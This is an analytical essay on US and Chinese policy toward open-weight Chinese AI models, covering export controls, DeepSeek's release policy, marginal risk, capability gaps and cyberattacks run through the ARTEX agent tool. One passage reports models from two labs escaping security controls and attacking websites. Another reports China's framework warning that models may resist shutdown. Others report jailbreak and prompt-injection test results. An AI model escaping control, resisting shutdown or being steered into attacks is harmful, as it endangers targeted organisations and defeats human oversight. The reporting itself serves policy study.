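After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Officials also floated emergency economic powers, warning letters from financial regulators and export controls on what American companies import, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models*. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning particular models to a blanket ban.

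On 24 July Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that additions to the Entity List seemed certain. But Reuters reported in November that officials had stopped short of punishing or restricting Chinese AI companies over the issue. They were discussing a rule that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. The rule was meant to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing, and Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support.

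The table shows how little of this had become policy by early December.

| Measure | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian systems | In force; order made public in October | Mint |
| Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts | Recommended, not enacted | Yeni Safak |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened, not imposed | The Straits Times |
| General ban on Chinese open models | Discussed, not adopted | The Straits Times |
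| Compulsory disclosure by companies | Under discussion | The Straits Times |

The Commerce Department also announced an interim rule in November to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely. The rule limits what those companies can train, but it does not restrict which models Americans may download.

Pressure can lead companies to consider dropping Chinese models even without a rule against using them. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor also has a commercial reason to switch, since its new owner, SpaceX, develops the rival Grok models.

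### Replies from China and from American users

Beijing denies the distillation charge. China's embassy in Washington called Kratsios's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian had said in March that China encourages open source to make AI more accessible. Analysts quoted in Chinese state media say Washington is protecting a monopoly. In Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), they call the lawmakers' inquiry to DoorDash politically driven and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers.

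Chinese developers have replied less fully. Moonshot and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions in November. In June, after the Commerce Department cut off worldwide access to two Anthropic models over cyber risks, Z.ai's founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models", according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. His company released GLM-5.2 the next day, at roughly a fifth of the cost of leading American models. The cutoff supports his implied sales pitch, because it gives foreign customers who fear dependence on Beijing a reason to fear dependence on Washington too.

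American users mostly defend the models on practical grounds. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The heads of the crypto company Coinbase and the AI start-up Lindy have publicly praised the savings from using the models, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot. Running a model on a company's own machines also addresses part of the security objection, as Airbnb's case shows.

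Some American critics share Beijing's suspicion that security arguments protect incumbents. CEPA's *AI Confusion* describes a camp in Washington that believes restrictions would benefit only expensive proprietary models. Brookings compares the restrictions with tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice in America while Chinese makers gained ground elsewhere. Critics can also point to statements by officials. When CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged companies to stop distillation, he warned that it could close the gap with American companies, which is a commercial concern as well as a security one.

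The charge fits a general ban much better than it fits the House recommendations. A ban would remove some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheapest competitors, while the chairmen want to create new competitors and let them train on the incumbents' models.

### Whether the measures fit American support for open models

Most of the House recommendations are compatible with the White House's AI Action Plan, which endorses open models. Funding American open models pursues the plan's aim more forcefully than the plan does. A government that refuses to buy Chinese models is making an ordinary choice as a customer, and a bill of materials would give all customers useful information.

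The disclosure idea is less even-handed. A rule that covered only Chinese models would work as what Reuters called a "name and shame" campaign, and customers would still not know which other models they were dealing with. Requiring companies to name the base model whatever its origin would fit better with support for openness.

A general ban would conflict with that support. The government would have to stop Americans from using a file that anyone can download, and decide when an adapted model stops being Chinese. Composer 2 is an American product built on Chinese weights, and some American open models are also adapted from Chinese ones. A rule that counted all adapted models as Chinese would outlaw some of the American alternatives Washington wants to promote.

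The Atlantic Council proposes regulating conduct instead of origin. Under such a rule, a developer based anywhere might lose access to the American market for fraudulent distillation or for failing a security test. Moonshot could meet this standard by changing its behaviour. Rules based on origin would apply to the company however much safety work it did, so they give Chinese developers little reason to release models more carefully.

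However, tests can miss hidden triggers, so a model's origin remains a reasonable basis for caution in the most sensitive systems. For other uses, a rule based on how models behave would need regular testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has assessed at least one Z.ai model, but the administration's voluntary tests still leave out open-weight models, which MacCarthy (2026) criticizes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

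## China's own limits on open release

In late 2026 Chinese ministries and companies began moving towards a middle position on open models. Under this position, developers should publish model weights by default, but the conditions for release should tighten as models become more capable. A developer that cannot meet the strictest conditions should not release the weights. A small translation model would face almost no conditions, while a model that could help someone hack a power grid would need tests, approval and perhaps the removal of some capabilities.

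How much these conditions limit open release depends heavily on what triggers stricter ones and who decides whether a developer has met them. China's Ministry of Commerce would tighten them based largely on a model's size and ranking, while DeepSeek compares each model's dangerous capabilities with those of rival models.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most influential AI standards committee, TC260, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has revised it every September since. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the 2025 edition as a response to the worldwide spread of open-source models. In that edition, the committee added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to its list of risks and introduced a risk-grading scheme for regulators in each industry to adapt.

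In Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, the committee officially warned for the first time that the most powerful models may get around their safeguards and resist shutdown, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. This is a particular problem for open models, because their developers cannot shut down copies that other people run.

The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. TC260 writes technical standards. Sheehan and Singer describe the 2025 edition as "not a binding regulatory document" but think it is worth reading as a preview of later standards and possibly regulations. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, guided the work, and experts from Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

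Researchers have proposed firmer limits, but these are voluntary too. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework that sorts frontier models into three zones. In the green zone, a developer may deploy a model with routine monitoring. A model that crosses a "yellow line", meant as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a more limited deployment. If a model crosses a "red line", the developer should stop until it has reduced the danger. Both lines are based on the harm a model could help cause, so they don't move when a competitor releases a stronger model.

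### The draft export list

Besides giving advice, the Ministry of Commerce can restrict technology exports. On 16 October 2026, it and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Companies need a licence to export restricted technologies and may not export banned ones. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed restrictions among those 23 in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

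The table shows how the ministries would treat different ways of taking AI abroad. It is based on the law firm's analysis and the Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters, which IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Export technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code | Banned |
| Export a model trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category | Banned |
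| Export certain AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities | Licence |
| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Run a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Publish a restricted model's weights as open source | Automatic licence |
| Sell foreigners access to a restricted model through an app or API | Not covered |
| Share technology that is already public | Not covered |

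The ministries treat vulnerability-finding more leniently than malware because defenders, like attackers, need to know where a system is weak.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft rules would restrict a general-purpose model if it was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, had at least two trillion weights, or had "global leading capability". The computing threshold matches the one in the American rule that the Trump administration rescinded in 2025. No Chinese model would have met it when the draft appeared, because the largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that amount.

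The size condition would have covered four Chinese models at that point, including Kimi K3, and it also covers Kimi K3.1 Pro. More will follow, since Alibaba announced plans in September for models of five to ten trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. But size is a crude measure of danger. A developer could avoid the condition by stopping at 1.9 trillion weights, and a well-trained smaller model may be better at hacking than a larger one.

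"Global leading" means a place in the world's top ten, but the ministries don't specify a ranking. ChinaTalk points out that a model might qualify on a single measure, and the possible measures include worldwide use, training efficiency and safety. Read literally, the draft could require a company to get a licence because its model was one of the ten safest in the world, though the final text will presumably correct this.

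The export list was still a draft when Jincheng Tongda & Neal wrote about it on 17 November, two days after the public comment period ended. But one requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before they sell any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them for foreign use or transfer control of them to a foreign owner. Registration lets the ministry see what is leaving the country, but it is not a licence. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that had imposed such a system while still in draft.

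Open releases continued in the first weeks of registration. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to an account run by China's state broadcaster and quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks later.

The proposed treatment of open release looks odd if the aim is to prevent misuse. Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one bank in Jakarta, but could get an automatic one to publish the same weights for everybody, including criminals. The 2025 American rule had a similar gap, since it controlled private exports of weights but exempted published ones. Both governments evidently wanted to keep the benefits of open models. The Chinese version would at least give officials notice of a release and a chance to object.

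An automatic licence should not help with a banned technology, because nobody can license a banned export. It is less clear when a general-purpose model that is good at writing malware becomes a banned malware tool. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that classification may depend on whether a system is specifically or mainly meant for a sensitive use. If so, most general-purpose models would fall outside the ban.

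### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. In July its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that openness was an unshakeable principle and that even the strongest models would be open, according to Russian-language accounts quoted in AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. The December policy makes that promise conditional. DeepSeek has not closed any particular model and says it wants to manage risk without treating openness as a risk in itself.

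The company assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. In each area it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the global frontier, and assigns one of three levels. The conditions below come from IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
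|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Publication allowed |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, explicit approval and a test without guardrails; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek shows and records a sufficient safety margin |

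A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek says it will not accept. In a red-line analysis, staff estimate the risk that remains after all the safeguards and the safety margin, which is the distance between that risk and the line. At L2, an internal ethics committee must approve the release, according to Inc. Russia. If DeepSeek cannot show an adequate margin at L3, it can delay the release, substitute another version or restrict particular capabilities.

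DeepSeek decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights, so it may approve a model for its website and API but withhold the weights. It tests models it is considering for publication with the online filters switched off, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This test is sensible but less demanding than the harmful fine-tuning that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss.

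Suppose DeepSeek builds a model called Heron, and its staff score the model's dangerous capability in each area from 0 to 100. Heron and the numbers in this example are invented.

| Risk area | Strongest open model | Global frontier | Heron | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 85 | 88 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 60 | 80 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 75 | 65 | L2 |
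| Loss of control | 50 | 70 | 40 | L1 |

Heron is at L2 for manipulation because matching the strongest open model is enough to reach that level. Its poor score in chemistry and biology does not offset its skill at hacking. Its overall ranking doesn't matter either, because a model can trail the leaders in general and still be alarmingly good at one task, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains.

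DeepSeek might decide that filters and monitoring make Heron safe enough to host. To publish the weights, it would have to show a sufficient margin on cyberattacks without relying on those filters. If it could not, it could launch Heron as a closed model or, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, remove some of the hacking skill. If the altered version scored 78 for cyberattacks, it would drop to L2, and DeepSeek could publish it after the analysis, approval and tests that L2 requires. If it scored 69, it would drop to L1 for cyberattacks, but the L2 conditions would still apply because of its manipulation level.

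### When a rival moves the bar

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies release. Suppose a month later a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 90 for cyberattacks. Heron still scores 88, but it is now weaker than the strongest open model. It therefore falls from L3 to L1 in that area, and DeepSeek no longer has to show a safety margin on cyberattacks.

If attackers can already download a better hacking model, publishing Heron may add little danger. But it could still add some, for example if Heron can run on a single machine and the better model needs a data centre.

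The comparison with closed models is harder to defend. Suppose instead that no new open model appears, but OpenAI launches a hosted one that scores 95. Heron is now below the frontier and drops to L2. But nobody can download OpenAI's model, so publishing Heron would still help attackers nearly as much as it would have the week before. DeepSeek could reply, perhaps correctly, that defenders have had time to find and fix flaws with the stronger model, but the level drops even if they haven't.

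Red-line analysis limits the problem at L2, provided that DeepSeek doesn't also move the red lines. L1 has no such check, so one careless release from a company with no policy could lower the level of every weaker model in the same area.

Relative thresholds have some advantages. A company can apply them without deciding exactly how much hacking skill is too much, and they require the most care from developers at the frontier, where nobody has much experience of the risks. Adding a fixed ceiling would address the worst case. DeepSeek could, for instance, refuse to publish any model that gives a novice workable help with a dangerous pathogen, regardless of what is already online. The Shanghai and Concordia red lines are closer to this approach, though somebody still has to define "workable help" and measure it.

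DeepSeek also sets its own red lines, estimates the margin between its models and those lines, and files the results internally. According to Actualno, the company bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage. Outsiders can test a model after release, as the Beijing group Fangcun AI did in October for a report covered in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, but by then it is too late to withhold the weights. American developers assess their own models in much the same way, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

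DeepSeek's record is a reason for some caution about the new policy. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that in December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies promised to test for severe threats and be open about what their frontier models could do. A year later DeepSeek released V3.2, an open-weight model that competed with leading American ones, but its documentation mentioned no safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have tested the model privately, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* acknowledges, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

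### What other Chinese developers did

Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety tests. In October 2026, according to Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released in recent years and found published safety-test results for only 3.6% of them, about 31 models. The figure makes the industry look somewhat worse than it is, because companies may test without publishing, and the total must include many small models and minor variants that hardly need a biological-weapons test. Even so, outsiders usually can't check what a Chinese developer did before releasing a model.

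Some companies have started to change the models themselves. In 2026, Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with reduced ability to support cyberattacks. Moonshot says it did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its claim is unverified.

Alibaba has also begun to withhold weights. It kept its large Qwen4-Max model closed in November, then openly released the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December. Google has a similar split between its closed Gemini models and open Gemma models.

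Z.ai has a more mixed record. Singer notes that it was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul Commitments, a set of international safety promises, when companies launched them at a 2024 summit. In 2026 it kept publishing the weights of its GLM models, although the House chairmen reported that one Z.ai model's refusals were cheap to remove.

### Safety, state control and money

Concern about safety explains DeepSeek's policy better than it explains the export list. Under the policy, DeepSeek could publish a model that led the world in translation but was mediocre in all four risk areas, because it would be at L1. A company looking for an excuse to sell access would more likely have tied the limit to general performance, because that is what customers pay for. DeepSeek could also lose business by withholding models. Openness has been one of its main advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic,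 and customers who need to run a model on their own machines could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot.

European law may also have influenced the policy. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term, and DeepSeek's four areas are almost identical to those that the EU's 2025 code of practice tells developers of the most capable models to assess. A company that wanted European customers would have good reason to publish such a document whatever its staff believed. If that was the motive, the policy could still make releases safer, but it would also be an example of a foreign rule influencing a Chinese developer.

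The Commerce Ministry also gives safety reasons for the export list. It says AI-driven malware could help terrorists or other hostile groups attack power systems, defence industries and government networks. This is a convincing reason to ban malware generators, but it does not explain why the same announcement covers solar panels, or why a model's size should matter more than what it can do.

State control explains those parts better. In recent years China has used the catalogue to protect technologies in which it leads, such as rare-earth processing. It added algorithms in 2020 after the Trump administration tried to force a sale of TikTok. The AI entries include chip designs and, to ChinaTalk's surprise, technology for minority languages. The ministries would also restrict some models trained on "important data", even if the data itself never left China. Important data is data whose leak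 could harm national security, the economy or public safety. The registration rule also covers foreign takeovers. Chinese officials had already forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that it was "more than routine maintenance", and that Beijing was signalling it would not stand still while relations with the West steadied. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw it as a response to Western governments' own demands for control over key technologies, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. But a government that mainly wanted to keep its best models to itself would be unlikely to offer automatic licences to companies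 that give them away. Beijing seems to want the influence that open models bring, while keeping the ability to stop a particular release if it changes its mind.

Commercial advantage probably explains most of what Alibaba did. Customers will pay to use Qwen4-Max, and the smaller open model still advertises the brand. The proposed export rules would suit this business, since the ministries would control private transfers of weights but not API access. DeepSeek would also gain paying customers if it hosted a model that nobody could download, though Liang said in July that he saw no advantage in closed models.

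A single decision may serve all three motives. The first refusals to release a model openly will reveal more about the motives than the texts do. If DeepSeek withholds a model that is unusually good at hacking but not especially profitable, that will support the safety explanation. If the Commerce Ministry stops the open release of a harmless model that is the best in the world, that will be hard to explain except as state control.

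### The export list and the call for open access

The export list would use named technologies and numerical thresholds to define "non-sensitive", the word China used in 2025 to qualify its call for openness. Foreigners will lose very little as long as the automatic licences are automatic in practice. The ministry says that companies could export almost as soon as they file, and that most AI technology would need no licence.

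A ban on malware generators is also consistent with China's equal-rights claim, which never extended to terrorists and criminals. An export ban, however, would let a Chinese agency or company keep using a malware generator that a security firm in Nairobi could not buy. A rule that treated all countries alike would also restrict the tool inside China. The temporary American limits on two Anthropic models in June were similar in that they applied to foreign nationals.

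The Commerce Ministry also promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. The promise is generous to the members, many of them developing countries, but it makes access depend partly on joining a group that China founded. That fits poorly with China's objection to "exclusive groups", though China can answer that it has invited even the United States to join.

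The list, like the earlier rare-earth licences, weakens China's complaint about American chip controls because the ministry again cites national security, this time along with "international practice". China can still point out that its list names no target country and would allow most open releases, while Washington designed its chip controls largely to slow China.

Whether a model is released publicly or supplied through a private deal could matter a lot to a developing country. A Kenyan bank could download the next Kimi if Moonshot published it. If Moonshot would only install the model privately on the bank's servers, Moonshot would need a licence from Beijing, and Kenya's government would have no more say in that decision than it has in US decisions on chip exports.

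## How much danger open release adds

China and the United States both accept that some AI should not spread freely. China's draft export list would ban malware generators, and in June 2026 Washington cut off access to two closed American models. Their disagreement over open weights depends partly on how much danger publishing them adds. Publishing a powerful model may add little danger if criminals already have one as good. Even a weaker model may add a lot if it makes attacks much cheaper.

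### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. It is the harm to expect if the developer publishes the weights, minus the harm to expect if it doesn't:

marginal risk = E(harm | release) − E(harm | no release)

Suppose criminals would break into 100 banks next year with the tools they already have, and a newly published model would raise that number to 112. The model's marginal risk is the 12 additional break-ins, even if the criminals use it for all 112. If the banks' own staff used the model to stop five break-ins, the marginal risk would fall to seven.

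The second term depends on what the developer would do instead of releasing the model openly. If it would host the model behind filters, criminals could still try to trick the hosted version. Open release adds more danger if the developer would otherwise shelve the model, because then nobody outside would have access to it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that anyone estimating the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add, has to name a specific threat, work out how serious it already is and how good existing defences are, and then show what open models add and how easily defenders could respond. They concluded that research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse was not yet good enough to characterise that risk. The evidence on cyberattacks has improved a lot since then, but the evidence on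 biology has improved much less.

A good test of the danger a release adds compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the new model. If people using it do better than people using a search engine and last year's open models, the estimate of added danger should rise. The estimate should fall if an equally good model is already online, or if the hard part of the crime is something the model can't do, such as growing a virus in a laboratory. A high score on a hacking test doesn't show how much danger release would add, because it measures only what the model can do.

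Judging releases one at a time can hide a large combined increase in risk. If ten releases each raise the number of successful attacks by 5%, the total increase is about 63% (1.05<sup>10</sup> − 1), even though each developer can truthfully say it added little.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The further open models trail closed ones, the less they help attackers and the longer defenders have to prepare. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap with an index that combines many tests of general ability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a separate estimate for that model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026,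 covers only hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a hacking index that Epoch added in October.

| Tester | Ability tested | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | The best available, from January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI, from Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
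| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Each figure is the age of the closed model that the open model matches. For the short tasks, AISI gave every model five attempts at each of 70 problems. The easiest problems require some technical background, and the hardest usually require at least ten years of cybersecurity experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

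To test models on long attacks, AISI built simulated company networks. One has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates a human expert could do in about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5 and was released seven months before the DeepSeek model.

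The simulated networks had no security staff or active defensive software, so the results probably overstate how well every model would do against a well-run bank. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and a determined attacker would. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the gap on hacking had narrowed. Epoch's October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch used different tests.

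The general estimates are rougher than they look. Epoch's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index, but the uncertainty ranges for individual models are wider than that. The range is about 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, an open model from April, and about 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5, a closed model from the same month. Developers can also train models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. The same correction would increase Epoch's estimate to nearly eight months, which is close to CAISI's figure. But testers often run open models through outside hosts, and the LessWrong comparison warns that poor hosting may make the models look worse than they are.

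A lag of four to eight months is a fair summary for the first half of 2026, but it is an average over many skills. An open model can catch up sooner on the skill that matters for a particular danger.

### What the gap gives defenders

Suppose a developer finds on 1 January that its closed model can detect a certain kind of flaw in hospital software. If AISI's range holds, an open model will gain the same ability between 1 May and 1 August. The developer takes two weeks to confirm the result and warn the software's maker. The maker needs another six weeks to find and fix the flaws, so the update is ready around 1 March.

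A large hospital that installs updates within a month is safe by 1 April, before the open model arrives, whether the gap is four months or seven. A small clinic that updates twice a year may not install the fix until 1 September. It would then be exposed for one month if the gap is seven months, and for four months if the gap is four. The gap helps neither of them if the developer keeps the January result to itself.

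The first real example was close to this. Anthropic finished Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. That developer competes with Z.ai, and its finding covers only one skill, but the US government's testers separately called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

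Defenders therefore had about five months, and only the selected organisations could use Mythos to prepare. Z.ai gave some other organisations a shorter warning. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that it reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and told organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August. A Chinese developer can thus do much of what American early-access programmes do and still publish the model.

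### How safeguards performed in tests

In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. AI agents built on this DeepSeek model were also on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates", so the US government was not a neutral tester. However, anyone can check the DeepSeek results because the models' weights are public.

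CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights directly instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, so DeepSeek's online filters did not apply. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, two of the American models, are available only through hosts that can add protections. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair as a test of DeepSeek's training, but it reasonably shows what an attacker with a downloaded copy would face.

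The newer models were not much harder to misuse in tests. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in 2026, but its testers easily got round the refusals. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, measuring how far each model got towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored far lower, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, though it beat GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the offensive work.

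Refusals matter less for an open model than these numbers suggest, because anyone who downloads the model can cheaply remove its refusals. Removing dangerous skills before release, as Moonshot and others have begun to do, is more promising. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from the training data is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but cannot eliminate the risk.

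### Attacks using DeepSeek models

On 29 October 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike described the largest known case. It said a hacking group linked to China, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used a DeepSeek model to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, nuclear energy and semiconductors, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*.

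The group ran the model inside ARTEX, an openly published attack tool that gives a language model a command line and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), a person still chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points, and the techniques were familiar. The difference was speed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said human hackers typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike as expecting such tools to let "small teams" attack many targets at once.

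It is less clear how much damage the group did. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, including some intrusions it considers likely but has not confirmed. In its own report, it confirmed that the attackers had gone on to operate inside nine organisations.

DeepSeek's low price probably helped. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the costs AISI estimated for its own hacking tests, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.5. For 200 such intrusions, the totals would be roughly $3,300 and $240,000. Vapor Panda's actual bill differed, since its model and mix of tokens may not match AISI's. A state-backed group could pay either sum, but most criminals could afford only the smaller one.

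The FBI gave a similar explanation in an alert on 13 November. It wrote that Chinese models were the most common in the ARTEX systems it knew about, led by DeepSeek's small, fast Flash models. It attributed this to their capabilities, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails" when an attacker presents the work as authorised security testing. The alert also linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

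The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reported that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, had found no attacks using Kimi K3, which it thinks costs too much for hackers to run. TeamT5 also found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started delegating work to AI, though something other than AI may explain the increase.

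Limiting only the most capable open models may miss the ones attackers use, since attackers seem to prefer cheap models that are good enough. DeepSeek's own release policy would probably put a Flash model at its lowest level for cyberattacks, because stronger open models exist.

### What a closed model would have prevented

It is unclear from news accounts of the campaign whether Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's own hosted service or ran a private copy of the model. If the group used the hosted service, DeepSeek could have noticed the attacks and closed the accounts, so open weights did not protect the hackers. DeepSeek could have done nothing about a private copy. Hosted use is at least plausible, because the second model Vapor Panda used was a commercial one that CrowdStrike couldn't identify, and the FBI wrote that ARTEX connects to outside providers.

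A company that monitors use of the model it hosts can stop an attack, but often only after it has started. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its closed Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts as it found them, but the hackers had already broken into a few of the targets.

Other attackers have used closed models. A Russian-speaking criminal used both DeepSeek and Claude in a campaign against more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries early in 2026, according to The Machine Herald's *AI-Augmented Threat Actor Breached 600 FortiGate Firewalls in Five Weeks* (2026). A Chinese start-up that makes hacking tools used ChatGPT to help it break into a Western think tank, according to The Straits Times. Closing hackers' accounts does not stop them from using other people's. Amazon found a group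 that stole customers' access keys to AI models and used them to pay for the search for more.

ARTEX can also connect to OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. So if DeepSeek had never published a model, Vapor Panda could have tried the same campaign with an American one. The group would have faced stronger refusals, higher prices and a host monitoring for suspicious use. Those obstacles would probably have made the campaign slower and smaller, but might not have stopped it.

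Some of the year's most alarming incidents happened during AI companies' own work, with no outside attacker. In the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped security controls and attacked other organisations' websites, including Hugging Face's. Keeping the weights private did not prevent these incidents, but it meant each company could stop its model afterwards.

Open release has probably already made cyberattacks somewhat worse, mainly by making them cheaper and harder to cut off. Another model about as capable as DeepSeek Flash would add little danger, since similar models are already widely available. A model that was clearly better than any open one at finding unknown software flaws would add much more, especially if it was released before software makers had used a closed model to fix those flaws.

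This estimate would fall if records showed that most attackers used hosted accounts, because hosts could then stop them with better monitoring. It would rise if investigators traced a wave of attacks on previously unknown flaws to private copies of a model such as GLM-5.3. Google's threat researchers had seen no hacking without a human operator by the time of the Vapor Panda report, and a confirmed case using open weights would also raise the estimate.

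### Biological weapons

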